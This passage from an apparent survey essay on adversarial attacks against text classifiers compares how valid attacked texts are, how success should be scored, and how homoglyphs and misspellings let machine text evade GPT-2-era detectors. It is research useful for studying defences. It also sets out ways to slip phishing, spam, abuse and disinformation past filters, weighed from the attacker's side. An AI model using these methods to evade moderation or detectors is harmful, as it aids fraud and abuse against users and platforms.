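| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | 44.4% | 82.7% | 15.4% |

The limit on word similarity prevented the most successes, followed by the limit on sentence similarity. The grammar check made almost no difference once the other two were in place, although half of the texts TextFooler originally produced contained new grammatical errors. An attack restricted to very close synonyms gained few extra successes from being allowed to break the grammar.

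These figures aren't each limit's share of the fall, because the limits affect one another. On IMDB, removing them one at a time raised the success rate by 31, 73 and 1 percentage points, a total of 105, although the fall was only 71 points. On MR, the increases total 61 points, compared with a fall of 76. A likely explanation for IMDB is that an attack restricted to close synonyms has to replace many words, and the sentence limit stops it before it has replaced enough. If the attack can use any word, a few replacements are enough, and in a long review they barely change the sentence embedding. This would also explain why the sentence limit restricted attacks more on MR, where the texts are about 20 words long.

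The result fits the evidence from *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* that sentence-similarity scores are poor at separating good replacements from bad ones. Most of the effect came instead from the limit on TextFooler's synonym-adjusted word vectors.

Readers' ratings are an uncertain basis for such exact thresholds. On a typical text, only about five of the ten workers chose the same one of the five possible answers. The workers also judged word pairs without context, and a set of texts can average 4 even if many of them score lower. TextAttack's *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints*, a documentation page for the software that ran TFAdjusted, nevertheless recommends taking limits from human ratings. Otherwise, each attack's developers would choose their own.

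The strict limits behind the 10.6% on MR also exclude some valid attacks, so that figure is not the share of sentences for which a valid attack exists. Morris and colleagues printed ten randomly chosen attempts on MR. TextFooler changed the label in nine of them and TFAdjusted in one, where it turned "clever bits" into "clever traits" instead of TextFooler's "clever smithereens". Most of TextFooler's other eight successes were poor attacks, such as one that changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable". But another changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which many readers would probably accept as having the same meaning.

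### Higher estimates of invalid texts

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) examined four word-replacement attacks on BERT and concluded that between 96% and 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve the meaning of the text. To get this figure, they had people judge individual word replacements, then used a probabilistic analysis to draw conclusions about whole attacks.

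Judging replacements one by one can make most attacks on long texts count as invalid. TextFooler changed 6.1% of the words in IMDB reviews, or about 13 words in a review of 215. Suppose people would accept 80% of its replacements, independently of one another, and a review is valid only if all 13 are acceptable. Then 0.8¹³, or about 5%, of the reviews would pass. But a reader may well feel that a review with two or three loose synonyms still has the same meaning. Requiring every replacement to be acceptable therefore gives a much higher share of invalid texts than asking about the whole passage, as Morris and colleagues did.

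Hauser and colleagues also support their conclusion with two defences. Adding similar texts to the classifier's training data prevented many of the attacks, and a further processing step cut success rates to below 5%. These results show that the attacks are fragile, but they are weak evidence about whether the attacks preserve meaning, since training on attacked texts could also help a classifier resist attacks that do.

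In *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) had people and GPT-4 check the output of five attacks. The table shows how much of each attack's success rate remained after the researchers discarded the invalid texts. PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of word senses.

| Attack | Labels changed | Still valid, according to people | Still valid, according to GPT-4 |
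|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 80.1% | 45.2% | 39.7% |
| PWWS | 87.6% | 29.0% | 29.1% |
| Genetic (fast version) | 94.3% | 28.8% | 35.3% |
| TextFooler | 98.8% | 17.8% | 20.0% |
| BAE | 99.6% | 11.7% | 13.3% |

The paper's abstract reports that up to 87.9% of examples are invalid, "even when equipped with semantic constraints such as BERTScore". That figure is the percentage-point drop in BAE's success rate, from 99.6% to 11.7%, once invalid texts are excluded. The share of BAE's successes that are invalid is almost the same, at 88.3%. But in this comparison, BERTScore was measured after the attacks, averaging about 95 out of 100 for each, rather than used to constrain them.

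A separate experiment on MR imposed such a limit on four of the attacks (all but the genetic one). With their usual settings, the attacks changed 86.2% of labels on average, and 25.6% remained after GPT-4's check. When Zhou and colleagues required a BERTScore of at least 0.95, the attacks changed 22.9% of labels, and 9.1% remained. The limit therefore removed most of the successes, but about 60% of those left were still invalid, compared with 70% without it. The exact figures are doubtful because the unrestricted texts already had an average BERTScore of 95.6, yet a limit of only 0.90 was enough to halve the success rate. The scores used for filtering and those reported afterwards may have been on different scales.

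Zhou and colleagues also built a dataset for training an automatic judge. They ran TextFooler, BERT-Attack and PWWS on 15,300 texts from five standard datasets and kept the 13,797 successful examples. They used GPT-4 to score each one from 1 (completely different meaning) to 5 (identical meaning) and write a short explanation. They then trained TinyLlama, a small language model with 1.1 billion parameters, to produce such scores, using about 12,000 examples for training and 1,700 for validation.

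GPT-4's scores matched people's exactly in 72% of cases and came within one point in 99%. But a one-point difference can greatly change how many attacks count as valid. When TextFooler attacked BERT on MR, it changed 93.9% of labels. Its success rate falls to 50.3% if the researcher requires a score of at least 2 from the trained judge, and to 16.0% if the researcher requires a 3.

### Unchanged labels and changed meanings

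A check in *TextShield* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) seems to contradict all this. The paper presents a defence that detects attacked sentences and replaces the suspicious words with common synonyms. Restoring the original label would be wrong if the attack had changed the sentence's true label, so the researchers checked the labels of 200 sampled attacked sentences. The true label was unchanged in 96.4% of sentences from the genetic attack, 95.0% from PWWS, 94.3% from an improved genetic attack and 93.0% from TextFooler.

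Shen and colleagues reported this minor check in an appendix, without saying who judged the sentences or whether the judges saw the originals. Two of the percentages don't correspond to a whole number of sentences out of 200, so they may be averages over several judges. But the studies by Mozes and colleagues and by Dyrmishi and colleagues support the figure for TextFooler, since their readers usually gave its texts the original label. Dyrmishi and colleagues' readers did so less often for texts from PWWS.

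The studies disagree mostly because they asked different questions. Shen and colleagues asked whether the label was still right, while the others asked whether the meaning had survived. A film review with "clever smithereens" in place of "clever bits" can keep its label and fail a test of meaning. Shen and colleagues found that 93% of texts kept their label, while people in Zhou and colleagues' study accepted 18% of TextFooler's successful attacks. If both figures applied to the same texts, at least 75% of the texts would have kept their label but lost their meaning. This is only a rough estimate because the two studies used different samples.

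Zhou and colleagues define a valid example as one that keeps its true label, and illustrate an invalid one by changing "best" to "worst" in a film review. But they instruct GPT-4 to judge how closely the two texts agree in meaning. This matters most for classifying news by topic, because an attack can change the company, city and outcome in a business story and it will still be a business story. On AG's News, TextFooler changed 93.3% of BERT's predicted labels, and only 5.9% remained when a text needed a score of 3. Many of the rejected stories probably still had the same topic.

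Most of TextFooler's successes are valid by the usual definition, which requires only that the true label stay the same. Most fail the stricter test of preserving the meaning, which Jin and colleagues claimed the attack does. BAE may fail both tests. Its texts had the lowest rate of valid successes in Zhou and colleagues' study, and Dyrmishi and colleagues' readers labelled them correctly only slightly more often than chance. Shen and colleagues didn't include BAE in their check, so their high percentages can't be applied to attacks that take replacements from a masked language model.

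Text length also affects how often attacked texts keep their true label. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) present a synonym attack that needs only the classifier's output labels and few queries. They gave the texts from successful attacks to GPT-4o. The consistency rate is the share of these texts to which GPT-4o assigns the original's true label, and the "fully understood rate" is the share it marks as fully understood. The results below are for attacks on BERT with the smallest query budget, which ranges from 50 queries per text on MR to 400 on IMDB.

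| Dataset | Words changed | GPT-4o's accuracy on the originals | Consistency rate | Fully understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 14.0% | 91.5% | 66.2% | 38.0% |
| AG's News | 14.3% | 89.4% | 87.4% | 15.5% |
| Yelp | 8.2% | 98.4% | 94.7% | 32.4% |
| IMDB | 4.2% | 93.3% | 91.9% | 68.0% |

On AG's News, GPT-4o classified the topic correctly almost as often after the attack as before it, but rated fewer than one in six of the altered stories as fully understandable. This is the same gap between preserving the label and preserving the meaning, now found with a newer attack and a newer judge. On MR, which consists of single sentences, even the label was often lost, with a consistency rate 25 points below GPT-4o's accuracy on the originals.

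An incorrect label from GPT-4o doesn't prove that the true label has changed, because the attack might have fooled GPT-4o as well as BERT. Guo and colleagues asked ten volunteers to label 50 altered texts from each of two datasets, using attacks with a larger query budget. The volunteers correctly labeled 70.4% of the MR sentences and 90.6% of the IMDB reviews, close to GPT-4o's results. The short MR sentences again gave readers fewer clues to the original opinion. Shen and colleagues took their sentences from attacks on IMDB, AG's News and a set of questions sorted by topic, where attacks are less likely to change the true label than in single-sentence reviews.

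The fully understood rate is harder to interpret. Guo and colleagues treat it as a sign of coherent and fluent text, but a reader can fully understand a clumsy sentence and be puzzled by a fluent one about an unfamiliar merger. The attack changed about 14% of the words in both MR and AG's News, but GPT-4o said it fully understood 38% of the altered MR texts and 15.5% of the altered AG's News texts. Short news items are full of names and abbreviations, so GPT-4o might not have claimed to fully understand all the originals either. Guo and colleagues give no rate for the unaltered texts, so we can't tell how much of the difficulty with AG's News comes from the attack.

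Individual examples suggest that many successful attacks would fail a quality check. In a favourable restaurant review, Guo and colleagues' attack, LBA, changed "top notch" to "top buttocks", and a classifier built on a Llama model then labelled the review negative. They present this as an example of LBA's superior similarity and fluency. The review is still obviously favourable, so its correct label hasn't changed, but no reader would think the customer had written it that way.

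### Does a low rate mean that the classifier is robust?

Morris and colleagues concluded that classifiers are relatively robust to current synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. Hauser and colleagues made a similar claim about BERT. One reply is that the attacks were bad at finding valid texts. TextFooler stops at the first text that changes the label, which might be invalid even though a valid one exists. A classifier that withstands one attack might therefore still be vulnerable to a better search.

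This reply can be checked against Morris and colleagues' own data. They combined the strict limits with the genetic attack's search, which is more thorough than TextFooler's greedy search. On 1,000 MR sentences, the genetic search succeeded 12.0% of the time and used an average of 4,432 queries per text, compared with 10.6% and 27 queries for the greedy search. With TextFooler's looser limits, the success rates were 95.0% for the genetic search and 91.1% for the greedy search. Switching from loose to strict limits therefore lowered success by about 80 points with either search, while the more thorough search added only 1.4 points under the strict limits.

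Under such strict limits, an attack may have few versions of a sentence to search. Suppose only six words in a sentence have a synonym close enough to pass, and each has just one. The attack can then produce 2⁶, or 64, versions of the sentence, including the original. A search with thousands of queries could test them all. If none changed the label, that would prove the classifier resists every permitted version of that sentence.

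Zhou and colleagues' experiments support the reply more strongly, because they changed when the attack checks validity. In their first approach, they let each attack finish and then discarded its invalid texts. In their second, they put the trained judge inside the search, so that the attack rejected invalid candidates and kept searching. On an IMDB review, TextFooler's unguided attack changed "the greatest movie ever" to "the worst movie ever", which a check afterwards would count as a failure. The guided attack found "the noblest movie ever", which is odd but still praise, and this also changed the classifier's label.

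The guided search found many more texts that passed the judge. With a required score of 3, TextFooler's success rate against BERT on MR was 58.0%, compared with 16.0% when the judge checked the texts only at the end. Some of this gain must come from errors by the judge, since the attack can keep trying until the judge accepts a bad text. As a partial check, GPT-4 also assessed the texts. Averaged over four attacks, the share of MR texts with a success that GPT-4 accepted rose from 25.6% to 37.8%. On SST-2, another set of film-review sentences, it rose from 19.2% to 42.5%. These improvements are large enough to take seriously, although the judge was trained on GPT-4's scores and may share some of its errors.

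Even so, some of the texts the guided search accepted are poor. In one Yelp review, "it really wasn't worth seeing" became "it almost wasn't needed seeing". The guided attacks also took about 34 seconds to find each MR example, up from 3 seconds. An attacker could easily spend half a minute on one message, but a researcher who needs examples from thousands of texts might prefer the faster, less valid attack.

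Guo and colleagues' results show that a better search can also reduce the damage while the success rate stays the same. LBA and the four older label-only attacks in their comparison all start from the same kind of randomly altered text, so they succeed equally often and differ only in how well they repair it. The older attacks mostly settle one word at a time. LBA keeps returning to all the replaced positions. It proposes a random synonym for one of them and gives the new text x′ a value

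π(x′) = A(x′) × Q(x′, x)

where A rises with the number of times that changes at this position have helped to flip the label so far, and Q measures quality. Half of the weight in Q goes to changing fewer words, a quarter to sentence similarity, and the rest to grammar and perplexity. The attack is more likely to accept a text with a higher value, but sometimes accepts a worse one, which helps it to escape from a poor combination of words. It sends only accepted texts to the classifier, which saves queries.

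With 100 queries per text on AG's News, LBA changed 14.3% of the words, while HQA-Attack changed 33.7%. LBA's consistency rate was also much higher, at 87.4% compared with 73.2%, but its fully understood rate was only slightly higher, at 15.5% compared with 13.1%. LBA's better search helped preserve the topic far more than it helped readability, probably because both attacks still chose from synonym lists that ignore the surrounding sentence.

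The reply is therefore right about low rates that come from discarding invalid texts after an attack has finished, because they underestimate what an attacker could achieve by checking validity during the search. It is much less convincing against Morris and colleagues' low rates, which hardly changed when the search became far more thorough. Their experiment doesn't show how the classifier would cope with faithful changes that go beyond swapping close synonyms. "The film is well worth your time" and "You won't regret seeing this film" express much the same opinion, but TFAdjusted could never turn one into the other. Morris and colleagues noted in 2020 that nobody yet knew how well BERT would resist paraphrases that strictly preserved meaning and grammar. Language models can now write paraphrases easily, and Llama's rewrites succeeded in Pfründer and colleagues' test. This suggests that classifiers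 may resist paraphrases less well than close synonyms, although the rewrites' meaning was checked only loosely.

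## How should attack success be weighed against damaged text?

Suppose a spam filter blocks an email that claims to come from a bank. The fraudster uses an adversarial attack to reword the email, and the new version reaches the inbox, but it opens with "Dear custmoer" and describes the account as "refrigerated" instead of "frozen". By the usual measure, the attack has succeeded. But the customer knows her bank doesn't write like this and deletes the email. Crothers and colleagues use the example of such a phishing email to argue that robustness tests should measure whether the altered text still works on its target, as well as whether it passes the filter.

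The 2019 survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* sets a stricter standard for practical attacks. Their changes should be imperceptible and preserve both grammar and meaning, because people and grammar-checking software easily spot invalid words. The survey accepts visible errors only in examples that researchers use to make a classifier more robust. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out that "imperceptible" can mean either that the altered text looks the same as the original or that it is worded differently but means the same.

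### Senders who only need to be understood

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, reject imperceptibility as a standard for attacks by real opponents. Someone who posts abuse wants it to get past the filter and be understood, and neither requires hiding the edits. The poster may also have no technical knowledge and usually learns only whether the platform accepted the post, so an attack that needs classifier scores and hundreds of queries is unrealistic.

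Chen and colleagues want natural-looking texts for some purposes, such as training a classifier on attacked examples. For security tests, they care most that an attack succeeds often, preserves the malicious meaning, and uses few queries and little computation. Small edits, fluency and correct grammar come second.

Chen and colleagues built an attack called ROCKET to imitate what ordinary people do. It first adds distracting words that are typical of texts the classifier accepts, such as "Reuters" in news articles and "peace" in abusive posts. Then it inserts spaces or characters into words, or deletes, swaps or substitutes letters, until the label changes. They compared it with older attacks on BERT classifiers that returned only labels. Three annotators also scored 100 altered abusive texts per attack on how well they preserved the abuse, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (perfectly).

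| Attack | Success on tweets | Success on Wikipedia comments | Abuse preserved (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 12.5% | 0.87 |
| PWWS | 9.9% | 20.2% | 0.94 |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8% | 40.4% | 0.35 |
| SememePSO | 66.9% | 51.9% | 0.69 |
| DeepWordBug (stronger setting) | 85.4% | 57.6% | 1.03 |
| ROCKET | 72.4% | 64.2% | 1.98 |

BERT-Attack, which picks words that fit their context, removed most of the abuse. ROCKET, which does not hide its edits, preserved nearly all of it. ROCKET also used only about 19 queries per tweet, compared with BERT-Attack's 139. In one example, PWWS changed "toaster" to "wassailer" and lost the sentence's vulgarity, while ROCKET split a swear word with a space and added "peace peace peace". For abuse, these results strongly support Chen and colleagues.

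The altered tweets look very strange, however, because ROCKET adds "peace" 180 times to tweets that average 14 words. A grammar checker found about 45 more errors per tweet, yet perplexity fell by about 98%. Chen and colleagues suspect that perplexity fell because the language model was trained on a lot of informal text that resembles ROCKET's output. Repetition is a simpler explanation, because after a few dozen copies of "peace" the next one is easy to predict. On a set of product reviews, where ROCKET adds "up" only 11 times, perplexity rose.

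The case is weaker for text other than abuse. No attack succeeded on more than 6.5% of texts in either email collection, so the experiments don't show that crude edits get spam through. For fake reviews, DeepWordBug scored a perfect 2.00 for preserving the malicious meaning, which Chen and colleagues define as inauthentic or untrue comment. A fake review full of misspellings is still fake, but this score doesn't measure whether a shopper would believe it.

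Chen and colleagues accept that spam and fake news get a better response when they read naturally. They put the attacker's main goals ahead of text quality only when the two conflict. This is compatible with Crothers and colleagues' argument if those goals include persuading the reader when the message depends on persuasion.

Their direct evidence about real attackers is also limited. It includes a few altered social media posts, the experience of practitioners, and their own intuition. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) extracted more than 600,000 altered spellings that people had actually written. An attack that reuses these spellings succeeded about 83% of the time against BERT and 91% against RoBERTa. Le and colleagues still count stealth as a goal, alongside success and preserved meaning. Readers may find a familiar misspelling less suspicious than a random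 one, so an attack can be both realistic and discreet.

### What each sender needs

A phisher needs the recipient to trust a message and act on it. An attack must leave the link, the phone number and the name of the bank unchanged. The text must also look genuine, and because watching for errors is standard security advice, one typo can do more harm than a loose synonym.

An advertiser who sends spam can tolerate more visible damage. Readers can still recognize the product in "Cheap w@tches", and the advertisement can work as long as the link does. *From Hero to Zéroe* (2020) considers simple character edits more plausible than synonym replacement in spam and on social media, where senders usually can't see how the classifier works and readers only have to decipher the message. A fake invoice is also spam, but it has to be as credible as a phishing email.

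When an attack rewrites an abusive message, the most serious damage is losing the insult or the target's name. *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (2024) designs attacks that keep the abusive language but make the classifier label it benign. Odd spelling rarely helps the victim, who can still read the message, but it could matter to the sender if it prompts other users to report the post.

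Disinformation depends on particular claims and on readers' trust. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, imagine a campaign with the headline "Radioactive dust approaching after fire in a Ukrainian power plant!" Replacing "approaching" with "coming" does the campaign no harm, but losing "radioactive" would ruin the story. Spelling errors could also make the source look unreliable. An operation that floods a public consultation with comments can tolerate more damage to its text if officials only count the submissions.

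When a student submits a machine-written essay, a teacher reads it closely and marks it, so any changes made to fool a detector have to preserve the argument, facts and references. Awkward synonyms can lower the mark or make the teacher suspicious, even if the detector labels the essay human. Replacing letters with lookalikes would barely affect a printed copy, but a spell checker might underline much of the text.

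Ratings of meaning or suspiciousness only approximate these outcomes. Chen and colleagues' annotators judged whether a text was still abusive, not how its target reacted. Companies could test phishing more directly in the exercises they run on their own staff. They would send half the staff the original message and half the attacked version, with the filter off for both, and compare how many people clicked.

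### Counting texts that pass and still work

In a hypothetical example, attack A gets 90% of its phishing emails past the filter, but only 20% of those are still usable. Attack B gets 40% through, and 80% of those are usable.

| Out of 100 texts | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass and stay usable | 18 | 32 |
| Pass but are too damaged to use | 72 | 8 |
| Blocked | 10 | 60 |

Attack A succeeds more than twice as often as Attack B, but B produces nearly twice as many working phishing emails. Suppose both attacks cause the same kinds of damage in abusive posts. The ranking changes because this purpose has a different standard for usable text, which is that people can read the insult. If 95% of A's successes and all of B's are readable, A produces about 86 usable posts and B produces 40.

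The calculation multiplies the success rate by the share of *successful* texts that stay usable:

P(pass and usable) = P(pass) × P(usable | pass)

It goes wrong if the second figure covers all the attacked texts. Suppose the blocked emails have only light edits and are all still usable. Then 28 of A's 100 texts and 92 of B's are usable, whether or not they pass. Multiplying these shares by the success rates gives 25% for A and 37% for B, both too high. The general relationship is

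E[SU] = E[S] × E[U] + Cov(S, U)

where S is 1 if a text passes the filter and 0 if it doesn't, U is 1 if it is usable and 0 if it isn't, and the covariance measures whether the two tend to occur together. It is about −0.07 for A and −0.05 for B. A negative value is likely in practice, because heavy edits make a text more likely to pass and less likely to be usable.

An average quality score also doesn't show how much individual texts differ. DeepWordBug's average of 1.03 for preserving abuse could mean that nearly every text was ambiguous, or that about half were fully abusive and half harmless. Multiplying the success rate by the average gives the same result in both cases, so the researcher needs to know, for each text, both whether the attack succeeded and what quality score the text received.

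### Thresholds and curves

The simplest way to combine success and quality is to set a minimum quality and count only the successes that reach it. Morris and colleagues did this when they put stricter limits on TextFooler. The result is easy to understand if the minimum matches what the sender needs. For example, a study of phishing could require an unchanged link and a suspicion rating below some level.

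Choosing a similarity threshold is difficult. Przybyła and colleagues ask how many words an attacker can swap in a real news article before it loses credibility, and see no easy way to decide. A threshold also treats a text just below it as worthless and one just above it as perfect. For factual claims, checking the true label can replace a similarity threshold. *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems* does this by including the correctness of the attacked examples in an attack's score.

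Plotting the success rate against the minimum quality score removes the need to choose a single minimum. Attack A might succeed 90% of the time with no minimum and 18% at the level a phisher needs, while Attack B falls only from 40% to 32%. The curves cross, so a reader can see which attack suits which purpose. Zhou and colleagues measured TextFooler's success rate at different minimum scores, which gives points on such a curve.

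Curves are harder to read with more than two measures. Le and colleagues use three, and TH-Bench, a later benchmark for machine-text detectors, makes a three-way comparison. Researchers can also report the measures separately and let readers weigh them. *Q-FAKER* (2025) does this for attacks on the datasets that Chen and colleagues assembled, reporting sentence similarity, perplexity and added grammar errors alongside its efficiency measures.

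### BODEGA: multiplying success by similarity

Przybyła and colleagues preferred a single number. Their benchmark, BODEGA, tests attacks on classifiers for partisan news, propaganda, false claims and rumours. It scores each altered text x′ against its original x:

BODEGA(x, x′) = Con(x, x′) × Sem(x, x′) × Char(x, x′)

Con is 1 if the classifier's decision changes and 0 if it doesn't. Sem is a similarity score from BLEURT, a model trained to judge how closely one sentence matches another in meaning. Przybyła and colleagues chose it partly because its training covers contradictions. Char is 1 minus the ratio of the edit distance to the length of the longer text. BODEGA multiplies the three scores for each text, then averages the products over all texts, including those that score 0. This order avoids the error described above.

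Changing "approaching" to "coming" in the headline about radioactive dust takes seven edits in 67 characters, so Char is 1 − 7/67, or 0.90. If Sem were 0.85, the score would be 0.76 if the classifier changed its decision and 0 if it didn't.

These are some of the results, averaged over four classifiers:

| Task | Attack | Decisions changed | Sem | Char | BODEGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan news | BERT-Attack | 90% | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
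| Partisan news | DeepWordBug | 33% | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Partisan news | SCPN (rewrites sentences) | 82% | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Propaganda | Genetic | 84% | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| False claims | BERT-Attack | 83% | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Rumours | BERT-Attack | 62% | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.25 |

SCPN changed the classifier's decision on 82% of the news articles, but its output had almost nothing in common with the originals, and its score rounds to zero. Judged by success rate alone, it would have looked like one of the better attacks.

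Attacks with the same combined score can also differ in ways that matter to a sender. DeepWordBug on partisan news and BERT-Attack on rumours both score 0.25, but DeepWordBug changes few decisions and does little damage to the text, while BERT-Attack changes nearly twice as many decisions and does far more damage. Char also lowers the score of any thorough paraphrase, however faithful, because a paraphrase shares fewer characters with the original.

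The larger classifiers were generally more accurate but not consistently harder to attack. When the attacks targeted only non-credible texts the classifier had flagged, the best attack on the false-claims task scored 0.52 against the seven-billion-parameter Gemma and 0.41 against the much smaller BERT. On partisan news, Gemma was harder to attack, at 0.31 compared with 0.57 for BERT. This mixed result resembles Howe and colleagues' findings on model size.

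To check the scores, Przybyła and colleagues read the 20 highest-scoring texts from each task, all produced by BERT-Attack against a small recurrent network. In 66 of the 80 texts (82.5%), the changes left the original label intact. In the other 14, including eight of the 20 rumours, the meaning had changed so much that the original label might no longer apply. Such changes are probably more common among the remaining texts, which scored lower.

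One of the 14 was the claim that *Hannah and Her Sisters* is an American film from 1986, paired with evidence that confirms it. The attack changed the year in the claim to 1987. This alters one character out of more than 200, so Char is above 0.99. But the claim is now false, so a classifier is right to switch from "supported" to "refuted".

### People check the scores in a shared task

BODEGA's scoring got a larger test in a 2024 competition, where six teams attacked three classifiers on five tasks. Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*, ranked the teams by their average BODEGA score. OpenFact won with 0.75, and SINAI came last with 0.35. Annotators then judged 100 successful texts from each team, with the changes highlighted. They found that the meaning had survived in 99% of SINAI's texts, the highest share of any team, and in 11% of OpenFact's.

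The annotators looked only at the false-claims task and one classifier, a version of RoBERTa, so every figure in the table is for that combination. The last column multiplies the share of decisions changed by the share of successful texts that kept their meaning. These shares can be multiplied because the annotators judged only successful texts.

| Team | Main changes | BODEGA | Decisions changed | Successes that kept their meaning | Changed the decision and kept the meaning |
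|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextTrojaners | Words | 0.82 | 100% | 7% | 7% |
| OpenFact | Words | 0.80 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| TurQUaz | Lookalike letters, split words | 0.71 | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | Words | 0.66 | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | Lookalike letters, words | 0.51 | 68% | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | Lookalike letters | 0.44 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

The two teams with the highest BODEGA scores produced the fewest texts that changed the decision and kept the meaning. SINAI's texts have the best quality, but half its attacks failed, so it isn't first in the last column. MMU_NLP and TurQUaz lead that column, but with 100 judged texts per team, the gap between them is too small to matter.

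The problem lies more in how the Sem score measures meaning than in the multiplication. OpenFact's average Sem score was 0.82, only slightly below SINAI's 0.89, although people rated their attacks at 11% and 99%. OpenFact often changed times and places, which can make a true claim false while leaving most of the sentence the same.

The result doesn't necessarily apply to the other tasks. A long partisan article can keep its slant after several words change, while a one-sentence claim may depend on its date. The judgements are also somewhat uncertain. The annotators were six participants and six organisers. The two who first judged each text agreed only moderately (κ = 0.52), and a third settled disagreements.

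Readers may still reject a text that preserves the original meaning. The organisers note that people may refuse to engage with a message that looks suspicious or distorted, for instance because of oddly shaped letters, and that the competition didn't measure this directly. SINAI's 99% could therefore overstate how useful its texts would be in a real campaign.

### What a text is worth to its sender

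A calculation of expected value can include partial usefulness and the cost of getting caught. For each text, it is

V = P(pass and usable) × u + P(pass but damaged) × d − P(blocked) × c − nk

where u is the value of a usable text that gets through, d the value of a damaged one, c the cost of a blocked message, n the number of queries and k the cost of each query.

This comparison sets u to 1, ignores query costs for now, and counts blocked texts as zero. If damaged texts are also worthless, 100 texts are worth 18 to the user of Attack A and 32 to the user of Attack B, as before. If each damaged text is worth d, the totals become 18 + 72d for A and 32 + 8d for B, so A is the better choice once d exceeds 14/64, or about 0.22. The value of d is probably above that level for an abuser whose garbled insults still hurt and below it for a phisher. A phisher's d may even be negative, because a clumsy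 email can lead a customer to warn the bank.

Blocked messages can also reverse the ranking. Suppose damaged texts are worthless and each blocked message subtracts c from the total because it puts the sender's account at risk. A's total is then 18 − 10c and B's is 32 − 60c, so A is better once c exceeds 0.28. A fraudster with one valuable account might therefore choose A, which produces more gibberish but is blocked less often.

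The number of queries also matters if the platform charges for them, limits them or treats repeated attempts as suspicious. Against the RoBERTa classifier for rumours, TextTrojaners used an average of about 15,500 queries per text and TurQUaz about 470. BODEGA records this number but doesn't include it in the score. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) instead limits queries to a number that a content-moderation system might realistically allow, and uses a language model to propose the rewordings.

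Researchers rarely know what a message is worth to its sender, so any single expected value would look more precise than it is. They can instead report break-even points, such as 0.22 for damaged texts and 0.28 for blocked ones. A reader who knows more about a particular kind of fraud or abuse can then judge whether it falls above or below those points.

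## How did the first studies of machine-text detectors measure robustness?

The first studies of attacks on machine-text detectors, published between 2020 and 2022, carefully counted the altered texts that got past the detector. They seldom examined what the edits had done to those texts, although an attack's value to its sender also depends on whether the altered text still does its job. Most of the text they used came from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and from models of about the same size and age. Language models now write far better and detectors have changed, so these success rates don't show how today's detectors would perform.

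### The detectors

Grover is a language model with the same architecture as GPT-2, trained only on news articles. Its developers wanted to study machine-written fake news, so they used Grover both to write articles and to recognise them. They added a layer that uses Grover's internal representation of an article to decide whether a machine wrote it, and argued that a model able to write such articles should also be good at spotting them. The largest version has 1.5 billion parameters and was about 92% accurate in their tests.

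OpenAI released its own detector together with the largest GPT-2. The company built it by fine-tuning RoBERTa, or training the existing model further for one particular task, on 250,000 human-written web texts and 250,000 texts by GPT-2. Stiff and Johansson (2021) found in *Detecting computer-generated disinformation* that this detector generally performed better than Grover on text from unfamiliar sources. Both were less reliable on short posts. The larger version of OpenAI's detector was 91% accurate on news articles from Grover's largest model, but only 67% accurate on tweets.

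An older kind of detector calculates a few statistics for each text, such as average sentence length or how often it repeats common words, and passes them to a simple classifier. It doesn't use a neural network to represent the text, so an edit that changes RoBERTa's prediction may hardly affect it.

### Lookalike letters and random misspellings

Wolff and Wolff (2020), in *Attacking Neural Text Detectors*, chose their edits without using the detector. They took 5,000 GPT-2 texts, of which OpenAI's detector recognised 97.44% as machine-written. In one attack, they replaced Latin letters with Cyrillic ones that look the same. Replacing 1.5% of a text's characters, all of them "a" or "e", cut the share recognised to 13.57%. Replacing every "a" and "e" cut it to 0.26%. In another attack, they swapped 5% of the words for common misspellings from a Wikipedia list, which cut the share to 22.68%.

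Random edits usually do less damage to a classifier than this, as in Gao and colleagues' tests of DeepWordBug. Wolff and Wolff explain their results by arguing that the detector had learned to recognise the typical features of GPT-2's writing but not those of human writing, so it labelled a text "human" whenever the GPT-2 features were missing.

They tested this idea with the smallest GPT-2 model. For each word in a text, they recorded its rank in the model's list of likely next words. The average rank was 14 for machine-written texts, 128 for human-written texts and 371 for machine-written texts with lookalike letters swapped in. By this measure, the altered texts were less like human writing than the originals, but the detector labelled nearly all texts altered this way as human-written.

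Wolff and Wolff describe both kinds of edit as relatively imperceptible, but they didn't test this on readers. The claim is plausible for the lookalike letters, although Google Docs underlined some of the altered words as spelling mistakes. It is less plausible for the misspellings, because misspelling 5% of the words in a 400-word article would produce 20 errors, enough to make most readers doubt a news site.

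*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) repeated the lookalike test with less success. At a replacement rate of 5%, or about 15 characters per text, 13% of machine-written texts evaded a RoBERTa detector. That share rose to 41% at a rate of 20% and was no higher at 30%. Wolff and Wolff's attack may have worked better because their texts were longer, or because it concentrated on the two most effective letters.

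### Grammar changes and targeted typos

Bhat and Parthasarathy (2020), in *How Effectively Can Machines Defend Against Machine-Generated Fake News?*, edited both human-written and machine-written news. For each kind of edit, they used 2,000 articles that Grover and OpenAI's detector had labelled correctly.

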